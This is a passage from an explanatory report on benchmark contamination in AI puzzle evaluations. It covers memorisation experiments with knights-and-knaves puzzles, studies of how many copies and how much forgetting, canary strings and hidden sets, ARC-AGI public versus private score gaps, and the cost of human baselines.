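With such ratings, researchers can compare old and new puzzles of the same difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) did this with tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on those from after it, which alone would have suggested contamination. But it scored higher on the newer tasks at the other two levels, with 33.7 compared to 28.7 on medium tasks and 20.1 compared to 12.2 on hard ones. There were only 40 tasks, so each group of the same difficulty and period was very small.

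Difficulty usually changes gradually, so another approach is to look for a sudden fall in scores at the cutoff. *InteractBench* (2026) tried this on programming problems with six models and found only gradual changes. But each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards, which smooths out a sudden fall. If a model solved 60% of the problems in each of four years and 40% in the fifth, with equal numbers each year, these averages would be 56%, 55%, 53%, 50% and 40%. The 20-point fall would look like a slope that steepens at the end. Separate scores for each year would show the fall more clearly.

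Giving the same puzzles to models with different training cutoffs deals with difficulty more directly, because each puzzle is then old for some models and new for others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) shows how large the effects can be when answers depend on recall. Models forecast events, some of which had happened before their cutoffs, and were 5 to 26 points more accurate on those than on later events. When the ranking used only the 94 of 208 questions about events after every model's cutoff, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change may be chance, since rankings are noisier with fewer questions. The effects would probably be smaller for puzzles, because a model can work out a riddle but cannot deduce the result of an election.

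Any of these designs needs more new puzzles than the existing studies had. If old puzzles are plentiful and a model solves about half of the new ones, a study needs about 100 new puzzles for a 10-point drop to equal two standard errors, and about 400 for a 5-point drop. Puzzling Stack Exchange produced 56 suitable puzzles in two months, so collecting 100 would take about three and a half months. Collecting the same number would take 100 days from Connections and nearly two years from the Sunday Puzzle.

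## Training models on puzzles deliberately

Researchers who train a model can separate the effect of exposure from the effect of difficulty, because they decide which puzzles go into the training data. In the basic design, they split a benchmark at random, add one part to the training data a known number of times, and hold out the rest. They also train a clean model on the same data without the added items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), for example, describes adding 200 reading-comprehension questions to a small model's training data, holding out another 200, and pairing each contaminated run with a clean run of equal length.

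This design separates two effects. Suppose that the clean model solves 40% of both parts, while the contaminated model solves 70% of the inserted part and 50% of the held-out part. Then

gain from having met the items = 70 − 50 = 20 points

gain from practice on the type = 50 − 40 = 10 points

Without a clean model, researchers would miss the 10 points. They can also vary what they insert, such as exact or reworded questions, with either the answer alone or a worked solution.

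### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues reported the main experiment on puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). They trained models on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out from the islanders' statements who is a knight and who is a knave.

*Logic-RL* (2025), a later study of the same type of puzzle, gives a small example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. An "if and only if" claim is true when both halves are true or both are false.

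- If Oliver is a knight, his claim is true and so is its first half. The second half must then be true, so Zoey is a knave.
- If Oliver is a knave, his claim is false and so is its first half. The second half must then be true, so Zoey is again a knave.

Zoey is therefore lying, which makes Oliver a knight. In the altered version, Zoey instead says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight." Oliver's claim still implies that Zoey is a knave, so Zoey's new claim is false and neither is a knight. Changing one statement therefore changes Oliver from a knight to a knave.

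Xie and colleagues wrote software that produces such pairs. It gives each person a random statement, tries every combination of roles (256 for eight people), and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. To make a variant, it replaces one statement or part of a statement until the new puzzle has a single solution that differs from the old one. Other variants change only the names, the order of the statements or the words for the two roles.

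The memorisation score combines success on the original puzzles with failure on the variants:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved in both versions) / all puzzles

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles whose variant the model also solves. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but solves the variants of only 40 of those 90, its score is (90 − 40) / 100 = 0.50.

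Unreliable reasoning also raises the score. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each version independently with probability p would score p(1 − p) on average. This is at most 0.25, so a much higher score needs another explanation.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of islanders. They made 50 passes through the puzzles with Meta's Llama 3 8B and five with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all its training puzzles, whether the training included worked steps or only answers. On puzzles with eight islanders, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, twice what unreliable reasoning alone could produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles outside the training set. Changing the logic caused more failures than changing the wording, so the models had stored more than the exact text.

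### Learning the method as well

The same training also made the models better at new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Recall cannot explain this, and neither can guessing, since a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually also helped with puzzles of other sizes.

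Memorisation and consistency can rise together. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 40% to 100% while consistency rises from 20% to 50%. The memorisation score rises from 0.32 to 0.50, even though the model handles a larger share of the variants. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama as training went on.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama only on wrong answers, and it still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. To make each wrong answer, they picked a number between one and the number of islanders and reversed that many roles. If each number was equally likely, an average of three of the five roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. The model may instead have learned something simpler, such as what a complete answer looks like. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but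 it did when up to half were.

Later work has partly confirmed the finding that practice carries over to new items. *Logic-RL* found that the amount of carry-over depends on the training method. When a model trained on its own shortest correct answers, its memorisation score rose quickly, but its accuracy on new puzzles rose only slightly. Reinforcement learning generalised better. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports similar carry-over on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Fine-tuning three models on reworded copies of 125 items raised their accuracy on the other 125 about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies did. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the gains were largely specific to MuSR.

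Two other studies found little or no spillover. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted benchmark questions into the general training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models improved on the inserted questions but hardly at all on held-out ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted competition mathematics problems, and the gains vanished when they changed either the wording or the numbers.

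The type of training probably explains much of this disagreement. Xie and colleagues gave concentrated practice to models that could already follow an argument. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so training had little ability to build on. Spillover should also depend on the puzzle. One method solves every knights-and-knaves puzzle, but the answer to a riddle about a cowboy's horse does not help with one about blood relatives.

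Researchers still use knights and knaves puzzles to study training. One reason, according to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), is that the task is unlikely to be in a model's earlier training data. This assumption was safer before Xie and colleagues released their puzzles in 2024, but researchers don't need to reuse those, because about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles are possible.

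### How many copies it takes

The best figures on repetition come from multiple-choice benchmarks. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks scattered through it. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is an efficient use of computing power under the "Chinchilla" rule.

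| Parameters | Questions held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points in the smallest model and about 16 in the two largest, even though the larger models were trained on more text, which should have diluted the effect. When all the models were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points in the smallest and 20 in the largest. In Wei and colleagues' models, even a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

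Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models had to write out a full solution, needed far more copies. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to 10 copies of the test set, then jumped at around 100. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies come to 140 million, or about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. All of Wei and colleagues' insertions, including books and biographies, made up at most 0.08% of the training text.

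The length of the answer helps to explain the difference. As a simplification, suppose that a model continues a stored solution correctly with probability 0.99 at each token. The chance of reproducing all of it is

0.99⁵ = 95% for 5 tokens, but 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = 2% for 400 tokens.

When Schaeffer and colleagues made the models' choice of words more random, accuracy fell more on long solutions than on short ones. In models trained on 316 copies of the solutions, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The answer to a riddle is usually a few words long, so a model should need fewer copies to recall it than to recall a page of algebra.

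Fine-tuning needs even fewer copies to raise scores. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. Its average score was 10.8 points higher than after training on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average by 18.7 points, so a few thousand leaked items produced more than half the gain of a much larger clean dataset.

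### Forgetting

A model can lose what it gained from training on a puzzle if it then trains on enough other text. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during one early stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued with fresh text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times in its training than on held-out ones. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model's advantage on the inserted questions shrank but levelled off before disappearing.

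In a repeat of the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, training on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each training step. If the learning rate γ and the decay setting λ stay constant, the share of an old update that survives T further steps is

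(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot faster than the formula predicts. They used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They did not test that model, and they acknowledge that early text can also influence a model indirectly by changing what it learns later.

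The studies differ on when copies of a question have the largest effect. Bordt and colleagues found the largest effect for questions whose copies happened to be spread evenly through training. Wei and colleagues found that models retained more when all the copies came in the last quarter of training, and retained nothing measurable when they all came in the first. Wei and colleagues' test is more direct because they trained separate models for each period, whereas Bordt and colleagues placed copies at random and then grouped the questions by where the copies fell.

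Models forget less when they keep seeing the same material during training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, with copies of benchmark questions spread throughout. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

A contaminated model's score can also return to normal while the model retains some of the information. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of GSM8K and of a programming benchmark into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end, contaminated and clean models scored about the same. The researchers then trained both on uncontaminated examples of the same tasks, and in most cases the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher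 than the clean ones.

Those gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each solve about 60% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points by the researchers' own formula. That margin excludes chance variation between training runs. But the gap appeared in both model families and on both tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did slightly better on similar benchmarks that had not leaked.

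### People and fifty bats and balls

The closest human experiment is the bat-and-ball study by Raoelison and De Neys, which gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem. For each version, participants first had five seconds to choose one of four answers while remembering a pattern of crosses. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. Thirty-eight people stayed wrong, 14 were right throughout and 10 improved.

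The 10 who improved usually found the solution in the unhurried stage. After one such success, most of them also chose correctly in the rushed stage, with new objects and numbers, so they had evidently learned a method. Boredom does not explain the failures of the other 38, since participants gave the right final answer on 99% of control problems, which lacked the trick.

*Upon Repeated Reflection* points out that the 14 had no room to improve, so the rate of learning was 10 out of 48, or 21%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. Some of the 14 may have learned the solution earlier. At the end, 17 participants both said they had seen the original problem before the study and gave its correct answer. Only 24 people were solving the new versions by then, so most of them had probably seen the original before the study.

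Participants were not told whether their answers were right. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, told half of theirs and found no significant average benefit beyond that of repetition, though a few individuals improved.

The models had an advantage over these people because their training data included answers. A fairer comparison is the training study by Boissin and colleagues, which gave people a short explanation of the solution. *Boosting debiasing* notes that a sizeable group still gets such problems wrong after a single training session. Even so, many people can learn a method from one explained example, while Xie and colleagues' models trained on hundreds or thousands of puzzles.

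### From experiments to public riddles

None of these experiments can show how often a commercial model was trained on a particular riddle. Counting the web pages that contain the riddle would not show this either, because developers filter their data, remove duplicates and add material of their own. The dose studies also mostly used exact copies, whereas a popular riddle circulates in many wordings.

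Forgetting probably reduces the effect of contamination more for obscure puzzles than for famous ones. A puzzle from a single forum thread may leave little trace in a model that then trains on trillions of other tokens. The riddle about the surgeon and the injured boy appears repeatedly, so the model never gets the long stretch of training without repeats that Bordt and colleagues' small model had. Score inflation on a mixed set of riddles may therefore come mainly from the best-known ones.

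The results also may not carry over to the largest models. The largest model any of these researchers trained from scratch had 8 billion parameters. Bigger models memorise from fewer copies, but they are also trained on more text, which dilutes each copy. Bordt and colleagues found that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. If that holds at larger sizes, forgetting depends on the number of tokens per parameter.

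By that measure, models trained on the same text can differ greatly. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion parameters had 214 tokens per parameter, nearly 11 times the Chinchilla amount. The version with 405 billion had only 37, less than twice that amount, so it should have memorized more of its training text. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish token or parameter counts.

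A developer could measure the effect in its own model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes inserting some test items into the training data a known number of times, measuring how much the model improves on them, and using that gain to correct its score on the rest. The study tried this in simulations with Wei and colleagues' models, using 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions were contaminated. To apply it to a commercial model, the developer would have to add the riddles before training ends.

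## Keeping puzzles and answers unseen

Tests for contamination leave some doubt, so many benchmark makers try to stop solvers from seeing the puzzles beforehand. Hiding a file only helps if its contents aren't already available elsewhere. If a benchmark's makers encrypt their copy of a riddle, someone who heard it at school still knows it, and a model may have been trained on a joke page that includes it.

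### New and generated puzzles

A newly written puzzle protects both sides of a comparison, because nobody can have memorized its answer. Participants can still ask a chatbot, and the puzzle may rely on a familiar trick, like the new Chinese sayings that reused old puns. Good puzzles are also slow to write. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that it set up its own studio to make small puzzle games for a benchmark, and that thinking of ideas was often harder than programming them.

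Software can generate puzzles in huge numbers, as it does with knights and knaves. A stored answer is then useless, but a stored method still works. The foundation has a rule for spotting games that are too alike. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games probably aren't distinct enough. Versions of the bat-and-ball problem with new objects and prices would fail this test, because one line solves them all:

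price of the cheaper item = (total − difference) / 2

Two separate programs would each contain that line, so the shared program is half their combined length.

Most riddles have no formula that software could vary to make new ones. The old answer still works if only the names change, and larger changes may remove the trick, as may have happened with some of the reworded stumpers. Someone then has to check that each new riddle has a single fair answer and test it on people, so generating riddles saves less work than it seems to.

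### Markers and locked files

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files, with a request that AI developers exclude any document containing it from their training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, and it can keep the original file out of training data if developers filter for it. It doesn't keep out copies that lack the code, which include nearly all copies of old riddles.

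A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model that can reproduce it must have received it from somewhere rather than guessed it. Reproducing the code is therefore a cleaner test than completing a riddle, whose ending a model can often guess. But it proves only that some text containing the code got through the filter, and that text may have been a web page that discussed the benchmark without including any puzzles. Failure to reproduce the code proves even less, since Golchin and Surdeanu's models could complete hardly any of the items they had just trained on.

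Makers can also encrypt the answers, and they often publish the password beside the file. Programs that collect web text then save only scrambled characters. Anyone who decrypts the file can still post its contents, and an AI agent that can run code could decrypt it during a test. Another option is to control who downloads the file. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Brainteaser dataset*, require users to share contact details before downloading a set of brainteasers. This should prevent automatic collection and gives the makers a list of who has a copy, but it can't stop those people from reposting it.

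### Japanese children's riddles

Some researchers look for puzzles in a language that developers are less likely to have targeted. *The Nazonazo Benchmark* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, since revised) used Japanese children's riddles called *nazonazo*. One riddle asks where a samurai ran after cutting a person. The answer is a temple, because removing the part that means "person" from 侍 ("samurai") leaves 寺 ("temple").

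The researchers recruited 126 adults through Lancers, a Japanese freelancing website, and divided them into six groups of 21. Each group answered 20 of 120 difficult riddles. Participants averaged 52.9% (95% confidence interval 46.6% to 59.2%). GPT-5 scored within that interval and was the only one of 38 models the researchers considered comparable to people. GPT-4o solved 20.0%.

Among the human participants, the most common score was 20 out of 20, followed by zero. If everyone had a 53% chance on every riddle, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 riddles, but the actual figure was 7.1. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that some people are adept at such riddles and others are not. Looking up answers would also produce perfect scores, and low effort would produce zeros. Both are plausible because participants earned 33 yen (about 20 US cents) and the answers are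 on a public website. The paper describes no check for look-up in the human test, and the researchers plan to ask about familiarity only in future studies.

Suppose that a tenth of the participants looked up every answer. The average for everyone else would be

(0.529 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.477, or about 48%.

If another tenth had given up and scored zero, the average for the remaining 80% would be 0.429 / 0.80, or 54%. The two distortions would nearly cancel, so 52.9% may be about right even if many individual scores are wrong. Asking about familiarity and recording the time spent on each riddle would have helped settle this.

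Mizumoto and colleagues argue that contamination of the models is unlikely because the website puts riddles and answers on separate pages, developers have little reason to train on *nazonazo*, and most models without search did badly. The low scores are good evidence that most of the models had not stored the answers, but they are weak evidence about GPT-5, the model whose score matters for the comparison with people. Separate pages are also weak protection, since a developer who collects the whole site gets both riddles and answers. Some models with search scored close to people, as would be expected if they had found the published answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a low level of leakage.

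Using puzzles in a less common language doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen them either. Mizumoto and colleagues note that Japanese is well represented in training data, and Gemini recognised the original wording of most of the Russian quiz questions in *CRESOWLVE*.

The full collection has 201 riddles. The researchers published 42 and released the other 159 only as hashes, short codes calculated from the text. When they later publish the riddles, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the riddles haven't changed. Hashing is a good way to make a hidden test checkable, but it hides only which riddles are in the test, because the riddles came from the public site.

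Mizumoto and colleagues have not yet tested models on fresh riddles. They plan to replace part of the hidden set several times a year, with 30% new riddles and 20% "anchors" that allow comparison between rounds. A set of 120 riddles would have 24 anchors. If a model solved half of them, its score on the anchors would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, too large to detect a modest change in difficulty. The anchors also stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. *Puzzling-Bench* also describes plans for quarterly additions.

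The researchers want a set of riddles that people can solve but on which a leading model scores no more than 33%, and they would replace riddles to keep its score within that limit. This selection guarantees that the model will score badly, so its score shouldn't be compared with the human average.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation's series of benchmarks, is the longest-running attempt to keep puzzles unseen. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

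*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as having 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One evaluation set is public. The foundation uses the second, semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' online services. It reserves the third, private set for a competition in which programs run offline for up to 12 hours on four graphics processors. The best-protected tasks therefore can't be used to test the large commercial models that most people want to compare with humans.

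Testing a company's model on the semi-private set means sending the tasks to that company. In *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's leaders acknowledge that this carries some risk of leakage. The foundation keeps the answers, but a company that saved the tasks could have its staff or a stronger model solve them.

Repeated scoring can also make a hidden set less reliable, even if no one reads its tasks. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. If a team had ten versions of a program, each of which would solve 20% of such tasks in the long run, each version's score on 120 tasks would have a standard error of 3.7 points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would on average be about 5.6 points too high, at nearly 26%. To address this, the foundation uses the semi-private set for the running leaderboard and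 the private set for the final ranking.

If the public and semi-private sets are equally difficult, a higher score on the public set may indicate prior exposure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives o3's December 2024 scores on 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1. Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports scores on both sets for a system that combines several commercial models. The standard errors below are calculated from the numbers of tasks.

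| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, less computing | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 points | 4.7 points |
| o3, more computing | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Land's system, ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% | 3.2 points | 5.6 points |

All three gaps are in the direction that exposure would produce, but each is less than twice its standard error. At around 75% accuracy, each set would need about 1,700 tasks for a 3-point gap to reach two standard errors.

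*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) compared published systems' scores on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, scores fell by an average of 10.8 points and a median of 6.1 from public to semi-private tasks, with results ranging from a 5-point rise to a 37.8-point drop. On ARC-AGI-2, the average drop was 2.0 points. Only 11 of the 82 papers surveyed reported both scores, so these averages may not be typical, and the survey elsewhere gives drops of 10% to 20%. The evidence suggests that systems have some advantage on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks, but it is too limited to show how large that advantage usually is.

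Outsiders can't check the hidden results in any detail. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation publishes results for each of the 25 public games but only overall scores for the rest, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page. Publishing the results for each hidden puzzle under a code name would let others calculate margins of error and see whether models fail on the same puzzles, without revealing anything about them.

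### Practice without a leak

As with knights and knaves, practice on a type of puzzle can raise a model's score even if no test item has leaked. The foundation describes how a developer could give a model such practice for ARC-AGI. The model invents new tasks in the same format and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks, enough to cover most of the rules that a hidden task might use.

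Let u be the score a model would get without any preparation, t the gain from practice on the type and e the gain from having met the items themselves. If the sets are equally difficult and the gains simply add, then

public score = u + t + e

hidden score = u + t

The gap between them is e, so it contains no information about t. Two systems with no gap could differ greatly in how much they prepared.

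NVARC, the winning team in 2025, scored 24% on the private set. Vahdati and colleagues report that it trained on 266,000 synthetic puzzles. In the 2026 competition, the top private score was 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These programs ran offline on tasks that the foundation had not released, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain either result. How much of the increase came from training on practice puzzles is unknown.

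A commercial model also appears to have known the format. ARC-AGI files store colours as digits, and when the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model only the digits, without mentioning ARC. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours ARC's own displays use for those digits. A model that knew the ten colours but not their digits would guess both pairings correctly only once in 90 tries on average.

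Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. That seems right, but the public tasks and the many programs that display them are enough to explain it, so it doesn't show that any hidden task leaked. They assert that models are now overfitted to the first two versions of ARC, meaning that the models' scores overstate how well they handle unfamiliar problems. They also say they can't measure the effect or tell whether developers intended it.

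Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's statement that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set. The foundation released that set for training, so using it isn't cheating, just as practising on past papers before an exam isn't. But it complicates the comparison with people, because most participants see the format for the first time on the day. The model's practice spoils a test of how well each side handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. Practice is fine in a test of skill at coloured-grid puzzles, as long as people get some too.

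For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation moved to games without instructions, where the player must discover the rules and the goal. It published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, and deliberately made the hidden ones harder and different in kind. This limits how much practice on the public games can help. However, the gap between public and hidden scores now reflects both exposure and difficulty, so it can't be used to measure either one separately.

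To show that a high public score can mean little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses, software that manages what a model sees and remembers, around three of the games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concludes that such engineering doesn't carry over to unseen games. But it also says TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness seems to have carried over to some games and not others.

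Removing a benchmark's name from the prompt is weaker protection. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes agents that scored close to the maximum on the 25 public games even though the researchers had hidden the benchmark's name and the games' labels. Two of the models were released after the games, and the researchers note that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

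### The price of a fresh human baseline

Every new set of puzzles needs new human scores, and good scores are expensive to collect. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with ten people per game and one attempt each. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each person came once, the basic fees were between $56,000 and $68,000, or roughly $410 to $500 for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark. The *nazonazo* baseline cost 4,158 yen in fees, less than $30. The foundation paid for supervised first attempts at unpublished games, so look-up and prior exposure are much less of a worry. However, the participants now know some of the hidden games and could describe them to others.

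Even this baseline needs careful reading. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only games that at least two of the ten testers had finished. A game that just one person in ten could finish would still have a 26% chance of passing:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

The 100% is therefore a group's combined score. For ARC-AGI-2, where groups of people also solved every task, Vahdati and colleagues give an average individual score of 60%. A model that scored 80% would be behind the group but well ahead of the average person.

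### What to report

No measure here makes a score safe without further information, so a report on a puzzle benchmark should state the following for both sides.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Where and when each one first appeared, and whether its answer was public | The same dates set against each model's stated training cutoff |
| Prior exposure | The exact familiarity question, when participants answered it, and how "not sure" counted | The exposure tests used, with results on new puzzles for comparison |
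| Exclusions | How many people or answers the researchers removed or replaced, and why | How many puzzles they dropped for leaks, and how many replies were missing |
| Scores | With and without the exclusions | With and without the suspect puzzles |
| Tools | Whether participants could use the web or a chatbot, and who checked | Search, code, saved notes, blocked sites and reasoning settings |

Readers need both human scores because a model's score can fall between them, as with Haigh's data. In that case, the researchers should say that the comparison is undecided.

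Test settings can affect a model's score more than any leak. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model tripled its score when the company let it keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A reader who saw only the two Astra scores might easily mistake the 37-point difference for a sign of contamination.
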